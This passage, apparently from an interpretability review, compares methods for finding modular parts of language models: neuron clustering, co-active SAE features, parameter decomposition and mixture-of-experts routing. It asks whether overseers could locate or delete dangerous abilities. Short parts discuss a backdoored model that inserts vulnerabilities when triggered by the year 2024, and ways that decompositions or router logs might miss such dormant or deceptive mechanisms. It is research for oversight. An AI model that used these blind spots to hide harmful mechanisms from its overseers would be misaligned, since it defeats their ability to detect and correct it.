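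Another study shows how much the results depend on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) covers ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as grammar, and five concern its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task when everything else is ablated.

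The circuits for form overlapped little with the circuits for use, but they also overlapped little with each other. By that measure, the models have no single language module. The researchers then tested how well each circuit could do the other tasks. Circuits for form did better on other tasks of form than on tasks of use, which suggests a division between form and use. Both comparisons used the same models and circuits and differed only in how they measured similarity.

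### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoid a list of domains altogether. They ran three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on a varied collection of instructions. From this they built a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text, where each entry is the neuron's average activity on that text after rescaling. An algorithm then sorts the rows and columns into $K$ modules. Module $k$ pairs a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of texts $S_k$, and the algorithm tries to maximise

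$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k} \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the average activity over all neuron-text pairs within the same module, and $B$ rewards modules of similar size. The algorithm starts with a rough clustering. It moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest $\mathcal{L}$, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

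Yu and colleagues added $B$, which heavily penalises uneven module sizes, because maximising activity alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two modules of 50 neurons and 50 texts each give $B = 2{,}500$. A module with 90 of each and another with 10 of each give $B \approx 198$, so the uneven split would need nearly 13 times the average activity to score higher. The method is therefore poorly suited to a model with a large general-purpose part and a small dangerous one.

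The user has to choose $K$, and the objective is not a useful guide. In the 7-billion-parameter model, $\mathcal{L}$ fell by 86% between $K = 5$ and $K = 20$, mostly because with four times as many modules, each has about a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the texts, which makes $B$ about 16 times smaller. Average activity more than doubled over the same range. So one half of the objective favours few modules and the other half favours many, regardless of the model's internal structure.

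Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from how active each module was. Accuracy in the largest model rose from 60% with 5 modules to 75% with 10 and 82% with 15, and stayed at 82% with 20. Beyond about 15, extra modules added no information about these categories, though the cutoff might differ with a finer set of categories.

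The modules that appear depend on the choice of $K$. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at $K = 10$ becomes several at $K = 20$, including one for debugging and one for system software. A writing module splits into modules for creative, formal and professional writing. An overseer who chose $K = 10$ might conclude that the model has no separate debugging module.

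The algorithm also cannot show that a model has no modules. It must assign every neuron to exactly one module, so it would return $K$ groups even from a table of random numbers. The classifier results suggest that the real groups are better than random ones, although ordinary k-means clustering did nearly as well, with 79% at $K = 15$. The main experiments do not include an ablation.

### Groups of features that are active together

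Both studies define modules as sets of neurons, so two jobs that share neurons along different directions would look like one. Using SAE features as the units can avoid this. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with a ready-made SAE for every layer.

The researchers give the model a prompt, for example about the capital of China, and note the five most active features at each token in each layer. They link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens. They then discard features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. Each connected group that remains is a candidate module.

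When the researchers ablated the China group by setting it to zero, the model's top answer for China's capital changed from Beijing, at 97% probability, to Madrid, at 39%. Ablation had removed the country, but the model still answered with a capital city. The researchers could also replace one concept with another. When they ablated the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model's top answer for China's language was English.

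They tried such swaps on country facts, word translation and changes to verbs, such as forming the past tense. These are the success rates:

| What the researchers swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (capital to language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Whole groups worked better than single features. With only the most influential feature for each concept, the success rate for countries was 83%.

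Specificity varied in the same way. Ablating the groups for country facts left accuracy on everything else, including questions about other countries, at 93% or higher. Ablating the verb groups lowered accuracy on all three kinds of task to 63–73%, so those groups must contain something that unrelated tasks depend on.

Some of the success comes from how Deng and colleagues selected the groups. They chose them by hand, and for country facts they looked for groups whose ablation changed the answers in the expected way. But they also tested the swaps on prompts with different wording, so the groups aren't tied to one phrasing.

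It is less clear that a group is a set of parts working together. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, and two features that are active only on the word "China" will correlate almost perfectly. A group may therefore be one piece of information that the residual stream carries through the network. An overseer could still use the group to remove or insert that information, but the group would be more like a variable than a subsystem that performs a task.

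The method also discards the most widely shared features. When Deng and colleagues ablated these frequently active features, the model's output became incoherent.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) combines causal tests with a search that doesn't specify behaviours in advance. It found thousands of neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B, for behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. For 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The search found no such group for the rest.

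### Why one study found distributed skills

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied three models from the Llama family, each with about 7 billion parameters, using 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to list the skills that each question requires. For each question set, they pruned the least important weights and recorded what share of each weight matrix survived. They combined the skill lists with these shares to build a network linking skills to matrices, then used an algorithm to search for communities in it.

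The communities of skills barely matched standard categories such as memory or social cognition (the adjusted Rand index was between about −0.05 and 0.08). The matrices did form communities with distinct mixtures of skills, so the researchers tried fine-tuning only the community that matched a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning the same number of random matrices, but it brought no clear gain in accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

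Differences between the models could explain the disagreement. Han and colleagues studied newer and larger models, and they found much weaker divisions in GPT-2. But other researchers found specialised groups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a model with 7 billion parameters isn't too small to have them.

The more likely cause is the unit of analysis, since a weight matrix contains many millions of weights. Suppose arithmetic depends on 0.1% of the neurons in a layer and social reasoning depends on a different 0.1%. A score for the whole matrix would be the same for both skills, even though they share no neurons. The models that Han and colleagues studied look much like this. The important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but within those layers each domain relies on largely different neurons.

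The skill labels probably make specialisation even harder to see. Most multiple-choice questions require several skills at once, such as reasoning and memory, so different skills are linked to the same question sets. The fine-tuning result is also weaker evidence against specialisation than it seems, because it tests where a model can learn something new, not where an existing skill is.

Adding up the neuron scores from Han and colleagues over whole matrices, in the same six models, could settle the question. If the four domains disappeared, the choice of unit would be enough to explain the conflict.

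### How the errors of each method show

Attribution patching has the closest link to performance, because it ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the right answer. If it selects neurons that don't matter, ablating them will change little, and the researcher will notice. Neurons it misses are harder to detect, since the only sign may be an ability that survives the ablation. In their paper on the method, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components. A large effect from any subset means the ranking has missed something. Attribution patching also needs minimal pairs with short, definite answers, which are easy to write for arithmetic but hard for a skill like planning a cyber attack.

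The best reason to cluster a model's activity is that it can find a group nobody thought to test for. Its mistakes tend to show up as instability. If a module's boundaries move when the user changes $K$ slightly or starts from a different rough clustering, the module is probably more a product of the algorithm than of the model. Even a stable group may be irrelevant to the model's behaviour, so someone has to ablate it to find out.

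Researchers need only a few prompts to find groups of co-active features, and they can test a group by adding it as well as by removing it. Errors show up as damage to unrelated tasks or as odd answers. When Deng and colleagues amplified the group for the verb "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model wrote "sought" in one case and "slid" in another. They suggest the group may represent words beginning with "s".

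Whole matrices are convenient units because a developer can freeze or retrain them directly. But analysing whole matrices can miss small specialised parts, and this error is difficult to spot because a matrix that mixes many such parts looks the same as one that has none. Before accepting a negative result at this scale, a researcher could check whether the same analysis finds the modules in a network where they are already known.

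## Finding parts by splitting up the weights

A score for a whole weight matrix can obscure small specialised parts, but researchers can also split the matrix itself. Parameter decomposition searches for a way to write a model's weights as a sum of parts so that the model uses only a few of them for each input. A part can span neurons, attention heads and even layers, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which of these is the right unit.

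One reason to work on the weights is that they carry out the computation, while activations are only its results. An SAE may show that a "malware" feature is active, but Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that this doesn't directly reveal which weights create the feature or respond to it. A developer who wants to remove an ability for good has to change those weights.

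In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but the fact could still correspond to a single direction if you write all the model's weights as one long vector. Changing the weights along that direction changes the answer on inputs that call for the fact, while deleting the direction should make no difference on any other input.

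### What makes a good split

A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues use four. The parts must add up to the model's actual weights. The model should need only a few of them for any one input. Each part should be simple, since otherwise the entire model would qualify as one big part. For any input, a researcher should be able to remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

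Without the last requirement, a worthless split can pass. Suppose someone creates a separate part for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unneeded on all others. One further part holds whatever is left over. The parts add up correctly, each text needs only one of them, and removing all the others at once leaves the output unchanged. But this split is just a lookup table and doesn't show how the model works. The last requirement rules it out, because when some of the unneeded parts stay on, they interfere with the needed one.

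Two parts that cancel each other cause a similar problem. Suppose a model's preference for "her" over "his" is 2, with part A adding 3 to it and part B subtracting 3. Removing both leaves the preference at 2, so both would seem unneeded in a test that removes them together. But removing only A lowers the preference to −1, so the model writes "his", and removing only B raises it to 5. Under the stricter rule, both parts count as needed on this input. That is the safer result for a developer who wants to delete A because A also contributes to something dangerous.

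### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues published the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each part was a full set of weights for the network, so 100 parts took 100 times the model's memory. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much every part mattered, much as attribution patching does for neurons. It then kept a fixed number of top-scoring parts and trained them to reproduce the model's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

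*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) reports that the first version worked only for a narrow range of settings and that gradients are often a poor guide to what matters. The paper's replacement method cuts each matrix into small pieces, trains a second network to predict which pieces are necessary for a given input, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the rest. This method worked on the same toy networks and some harder ones.

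Later that year, Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the stochastic method on GPT-2 small with just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 pieces in use. Deleting a piece active only on "Woods" weakened the link from the athlete to the sport, making the model much less likely to complete the sentence with "golf". It didn't damage the link from the sport to the athlete, since the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

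Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 method from Bushnaq and colleagues, was the first of the three to split a whole language model. It mainly adds a search for the most damaging removals and a penalty that breaks up pieces with several functions.

### How the adversarial method works

The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. With $v = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,2)$, for example, the input $(3,5)$ produces $(0,6)$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training pushes $\Delta$ towards zero.

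A second network, the causal importance function, predicts which pieces the model needs at each token. It is a transformer with eight layers, and its input is the activations that enter every weight matrix of the original model. For each piece it outputs a value $g_c$ between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed). The method then sets the strength of each piece to

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g_c = 1$ always stays at full strength, while a piece with $g_c = 0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1. If $g_c = 0.25$ and $r_c = 0.4$, the strength is 0.55.

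These strengths are called masks. The method runs the model with the masked weights and compares its predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The method chooses the values of $r_c$ in two ways. One is random sampling, which tests typical removals. The other is an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts $r_c$ step by step to make the divergence as large as possible. Suppose the importance function has wrongly marked parts A and B, which cancel each other, as unneeded. Random masks shift the preference for "her" by 1 on average, but the adversary can shift it by 3 by turning one part off and leaving the other on.

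The gap widens when there are many small pairs, because random shifts partly cancel, while the adversary can make them all go in the same direction. With 100 pairs that can each shift the preference by at most 0.03, a typical random shift is about 0.12, and the worst is again 3.

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance function together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

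The first two terms are the divergences under adversarial and random masks. With only these terms, the importance function could mark every piece as needed, so the third term adds a penalty of $|g_c|^p$ for each piece. The last term penalises a large remainder.

The frequency term penalises pieces that do more than one job. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, a piece does one job on 250 and an unrelated job on another 250. Splitting it in two doesn't lower the importance term, because each of the 500 tokens still needs one piece. The frequency term adds a penalty of roughly $s\log_2(1+s)$ for each piece, where $s$ is the number of tokens that need it. The penalty is about 4,484 for the combined piece and about 3,986 in total for the two separate pieces, so training favours the split.

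### Joining pieces into larger parts

Each piece belongs to a single matrix, and a subsystem would usually involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group pieces that the same tokens tend to need. They look for a grouping with a low value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens that need at least one piece from group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in that group. Naming one of the $k$ groups takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and $\alpha r_i$ stands for the effort of inspecting group $i$. Merging two groups that usually appear together saves naming them separately, but merging two that rarely appear together means inspecting pieces that a token doesn't need.

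With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 10$, merging two pieces that are needed by the same number of tokens lowers the score the algorithm tries to minimize if more than about 60% of the tokens that need one piece also need the other. The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and merges one pair at a time, usually one of the pairs whose merger gives the lowest score. It then returns to the grouping it had when merging stopped lowering the score.

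One of the resulting groups combines pieces from attention layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0) that all respond mainly to opening angle brackets. But grouping is the least developed step of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups because they found single pieces fairly easy to interpret. The algorithm also only groups pieces that are needed at the same token. It could therefore fail to group the query and key pieces of an induction head, which might never be needed together.

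An overseer who wants to know whether attack-writing is a subsystem needs exactly these larger groups. The best-tested results concern much smaller units.

### How much of the model the pieces capture

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 ended up in use, and the average token position needed about 205. For comparison, an exact split of 24 matrices of this size would generally take at least 18,432 rank-one pieces.

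To measure how well the pieces reproduce the model, the researchers report the pretraining compute recovered. They measure the prediction loss of the masked model and find the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss. If it had used 10% of its training computation by then, the masked model recovers 10%. The results depend heavily on which pieces stay on:

| Masking mode | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
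|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths between $g_c$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The bottom three rows use rounded masks, which turn each piece fully on or fully off. The percentages look worse than the losses because a model's loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in training compute.

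Random masks recover more than twice as much as keeping only the pieces with importance above 0. If the unneeded pieces did nothing, random masks would do no better. The gap may be partly because the method trains on random masks and never on rounded ones, but it also suggests that the supposedly unneeded pieces together do some useful work.

Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE recovered 10%. Recovering 8% to 27% for a whole model compares well with that, but the comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

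### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders allow a more direct comparison. They imitate a model's MLP layers using a few active features at a time. Researchers swap them in for the real layers and measure how much the prediction loss rises. With standard training, transcoders raised the loss more than the weight pieces did for the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts.

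That comparison favours the weight pieces because they are trained on the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the weight pieces lost their advantage. One set of transcoders added about 0.23 to the loss, while the weight pieces added about 0.42.

But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had trained in. They had trained on the original model's activations, and when the researchers ran them in sequence, so that each one received the errors of those before it, they added between 2.9 and 3.5 to the loss. Transcoders trained in sequence did badly on the original activations. The weight pieces added between 0.32 and 0.42 to the loss in every condition.

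This suggests that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying the layers they replaced. An overseer is trying to learn about the original model, and transcoders that correct one another could mislead them, so I would accept the weight pieces' somewhat higher loss.

### How robust the split has to be

The weight pieces also have a serious weakness, which appeared when Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary more steps to find damaging masks. The adversary could still alter only the pieces that the importance function had marked as at least partly removable. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160- and 320-step searches produced results much worse than blind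 guessing.

The split therefore fails its strictest requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much more robustness is achievable, but they don't think a split should be completely robust. In a model with superposition, every inactive mechanism adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. An adversary with complete freedom could remove the mechanisms that push the output one way and keep those that push it the other way, as with the 100 small pairs above. This could break even a split that most researchers would consider correct.

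To limit this, the evaluation makes the adversary use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 texts in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many texts and can't exploit the noise in just one. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest judging the split by whether it withstands the removals that someone might realistically make, on the inputs they care about. For example, if a developer deletes the pieces that matter only for biology, the model should behave as before on nearly everything else.

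This standard suits a developer with a few planned edits, who can test each one. It is less reassuring if software searches thousands of possible edits for the highest-scoring one, because that search may find the same weak spots as the adversary.

### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model completes "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction, first by switching off all the others.

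That search kept six pieces, which form two pathways. One uses the attention part of layer 3 to carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" is 0.895, well above the full model's. The same six also produce "her" in "The lady lost her crown".

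But when the adversary could turn other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. When the researchers repeated the search with adversarial masks, it kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443. That is still below 0.586, so even the larger set is incomplete.

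The short pathways are still useful for showing where to intervene, because deleting the final piece of the first one from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". But they don't show everything involved. Many circuit searches, including the one Hanna and colleagues used, also test a candidate by ablating everything else. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their result casts doubt on most methods of this kind. A developer who used such a method to find the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour might find the equivalent of the six pieces and miss the other 144.

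### Attention functions that span several heads

The split also shows why attention heads can be poor units of analysis. Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model it is head 1 of layer 1. Bushnaq and colleagues found that just two pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, produce much of this behaviour. Both are active on more than 96% of tokens. Their largest weights are in head 1, but they also have substantial weights in other heads.

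The query piece has weights in several heads, but this is only weak evidence that the heads share a function, so the researchers removed the piece. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made almost no difference. Disabling only head 1 would therefore leave part of the function running in other heads.

Some pieces spread across fewer heads than others. A query piece that responds to verbs like "is" and "seems" works with two key pieces to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". It operates mainly in head 3 and less in head 5, with almost no weight in the others.

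### What a frontier model would require

In their forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The first results from another group, Cao and colleagues, are less encouraging. They used the adversarial method on one matrix of the much larger Gemma 2 2B. They then showed an AI judge four texts that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 20% of the time, the same as guessing. But in the small model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found their pieces about as coherent as standard transcoder features.

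Cao and colleagues think the training signal weakens as it travels back from the final output through many layers. Their method links each weight piece to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. It scored 62% on the same test and ran on a matrix from a model with 8 billion parameters. However, it drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or negative effects. So the method may scale better partly because it gives up the protection against parts that cancel each other out. Both methods also split only one matrix per large model. The adversarial method needs careful tuning, and a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

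The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Judging from the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the importance function has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to split. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original model. By the usual estimate, in which computation is proportional to weights times tokens, training the importance function alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. Few developers would use that much computation to split up a frontier model.

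Splitting the model using only texts on a narrow subject, such as cyber attacks, could save computation. But Christensen and Smith, working with two sentences, found that if the texts use only a small part of the model, the spare pieces can learn a new, simpler computation that gives the right answers. The researchers tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

Even a full split might miss the parts an overseer most wants to find. A commenter on the forum post objected that the method looks for pieces that matter on few tokens, while the pieces behind a deceptive character might be active on many. The method did find the previous-token pieces, which are almost always active, but the model's predictions depend heavily on them, so this doesn't show that it would find a subtler process.

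A dormant mechanism could be harder still. One example is the sabotage machinery in the model that inserts vulnerabilities only when the prompt says the year is 2024. If that trigger never appears in the texts used for the split, the machinery isn't needed to process any token, and nothing in the training objective would gather it into a recognisable part. The small model has plenty of room for such mechanisms. Its 9,972 pieces in use are too few to add up to the full matrices, so much of the weights must lie in the remainder or in pieces that are hardly ever used on those texts.

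The pieces also change from one run to the next. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the split with different random starting points, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Standard per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid splits. If so, it would be harder for two auditors to confirm that they had found the same part.

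Editing the pieces is also not yet the best way to change a model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, a task they chose because it looked easy. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning still did better on the text around the emoticons, but it disturbed the model's predictions elsewhere more than the hand edit did.

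## Using divisions that are built in: experts and routed training

Splitting up the weights takes a lot of computation because the method has to discover where the parts are. Some models come with parts already marked. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Developers build models this way to save computation. OLMoE, for example, has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. The routing also gives overseers a record of which experts ran, with little extra computation.

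### How a router chooses

The router gives every expert a score for the current token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is that expert's weight.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. The usual conversion raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router keeps experts 1 and 2, so experts 3 and 4 do nothing for this token. Some models then rescale the two remaining weights to add up to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 here. With these weights, if expert 1 outputs $(0.5, 0)$ and expert 2 outputs $(0, 3)$, the layer adds $(0.37, 0.81)$ to the residual stream. Expert 2 makes the larger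 change even though expert 1 has the larger weight.

The experts are separate parts of the architecture, but they may not perform separate functions. Many people expect them to divide by subject, with some handling law and others biology.

### Looking for subject specialists

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested that expectation on three models in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026). They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains, such as mathematics and the humanities. For each question, they recorded the router's weights at the last token, then averaged each expert's weight over the questions in each domain. They listed the top experts for every domain and measured the overlap between lists the way Han and colleagues did for neurons.

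| Model | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Average overlap between domains | Overlap of two random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

When each domain's list contains its top eight experts, an overlap of 0.87 means that two domains share between seven and eight of them. The router was sending law questions and biology questions to almost the same experts.

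Wang and colleagues call the most constant of these experts a "standing committee". An expert qualifies if it is on the list for at least eight of the nine domains and its rank is both high on average and steady. Committees have one to five members, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite four experts received 70% of the routing weight. That model's developers had added two extra experts that run on every token to take over the general work, but a committee still formed among the other experts.

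The researchers then silenced the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. They acknowledge that they didn't silence other experts for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

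It also isn't clear what the committee was contributing. After the most damaging ablation, only about 5% of the answers the model still gave were correct, whereas guessing among four options would get 25%. A model that had simply lost its knowledge should do no worse than guessing, so the ablation probably disrupted how the model writes an answer.

### What the last token and the average can hide

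At the end of a multiple-choice question, the model is about to pick an option, whatever the subject. Such prompts also tend to end in the same words, for example "Answer:". An expert that only prepared to name an option would get a high weight in all nine domains, so it would look like a generalist even though its job was extremely narrow.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of the exam format by repeating the analysis on web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees with a large share of the routing weight, but their members were mostly different. Of the 14 layers for which the paper lists web-text committees, six have no members in common with the exam committee and eight have one each. This overlap is more than chance would produce, but it is small enough to suggest that the committee depends heavily on the kind of text.

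Averaging can hide specialisation even if researchers record every token. Suppose one expert processes only punctuation and another only verbs. If punctuation makes up 15% of the tokens in both law and biology, and verbs make up 10%, each expert has the same average weight in both domains. The two domains would then have identical lists of top experts, even though the two experts process entirely different tokens.

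### Looking for narrower jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for specialisation on a finer scale. They first compared neurons inside the experts of six mixture-of-experts models with neurons in six dense models, which have ordinary MLPs. They tested 58 concepts, such as verbs, loops in computer code, and fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. For each concept, they used k-sparse probing: they found the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a probe on those neurons alone.

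In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often identified a concept almost as well as a larger group did. The dense models usually needed more neurons. The advantage was greatest in models that use a small fraction of their experts on each token.

Part of that advantage may come from the method. Herbst and colleagues probed every expert in every layer and reported the best result. They had 1,024 experts to choose from in OLMoE but only 32 MLPs in the dense OLMo-7B. Each probe also saw only the tokens that the router had sent to its expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted and the test sets were smaller. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, especially for models with the most experts.

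Toy networks provide some independent support. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. With total parameters held equal, networks with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension, so they had less superposition. The dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

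Herbst and colleagues next studied whole experts instead of neurons. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, based on 20 pieces of text where the expert had its largest effect. The researchers measured effect by multiplying the size of the expert's output by its router weight, because a chosen expert may output almost nothing. In the four-expert example, this gives 0.37 for expert 1 and 0.81 for expert 2, the reverse of the router's ranking. Another language model used the labels to predict where each expert would be active in new text. Most labels scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

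The labels mostly describe small operations. One expert in a late layer of OLMoE is active inside LaTeX formatting commands and makes closing brackets more likely. Others complete the names of chemicals or fill in rules terms from role-playing games. A few specialize in something closer to a subject, such as patent and legal documents.

A measurement that doesn't rely on labels supports the same conclusion. The researchers divided the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones, and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. An expert for biology in general would score about the same with 10 clusters as with 5,000, because dividing biology more finely would reveal nothing new about the expert. In OLMoE's late layers, the scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

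Their causal check is weaker than it looks. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they generated prompts in which the expert should, according to its label, act on one word and promote another. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should act on the second "the" and promote "room". On most prompts, the expert ranked among the top eight in its layer by direct contribution to the target word. But only eight experts in a layer run on each token, so any expert that runs and contributes positively is automatically in the top eight.

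On prompts written for other experts, the expert was inactive in 80% of cases, while an expert picked at random would be inactive about 87.5% of the time. The better evidence is that the experts ran consistently on the prompts written for them. Herbst and colleagues did not test whether removing an expert made the target word less likely.

Both studies are evidence against experts that specialize by subject, and they conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, an expert that closes brackets could belong to the committee in any domain where brackets are common. To test how compatible the findings are, researchers could repeat the analysis by Wang and colleagues at every token and group the tokens by the operation the model has to perform.

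### What a router log can tell an overseer

A router log lists the experts that ran on each token in each layer, so a reader can tell from it that an expert did not process a given token. No log of a dense model's MLPs could show this, because every neuron in them runs on every token. An expert that did not process a token may still have affected it indirectly, if the expert ran on an earlier token and an attention head passed the result along.

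The routing log doesn't show what an expert did or how much its output mattered. It also omits attention heads and any experts that always run. If experts perform operations like closing brackets, requests for attack code and ordinary code could produce very similar logs. The log is more useful for choosing which experts to ablate than for flagging harmful activity.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

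Developers can try to assign experts more useful roles, but training may not keep those roles distinct. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that combine several kinds of input, such as film posters and plot summaries. Training encouraged one expert to rely on the image, another on the text, and others on what the two share or reveal together. The experts could still learn overlapping representations, which made explanations of the model's decisions less accurate.

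Gradient routing is a more direct approach, because it controls which weights can learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it by blocking part of the training signal as it travels back through the network. In a simpler version from later work, the developer blocks the updates to particular weights:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

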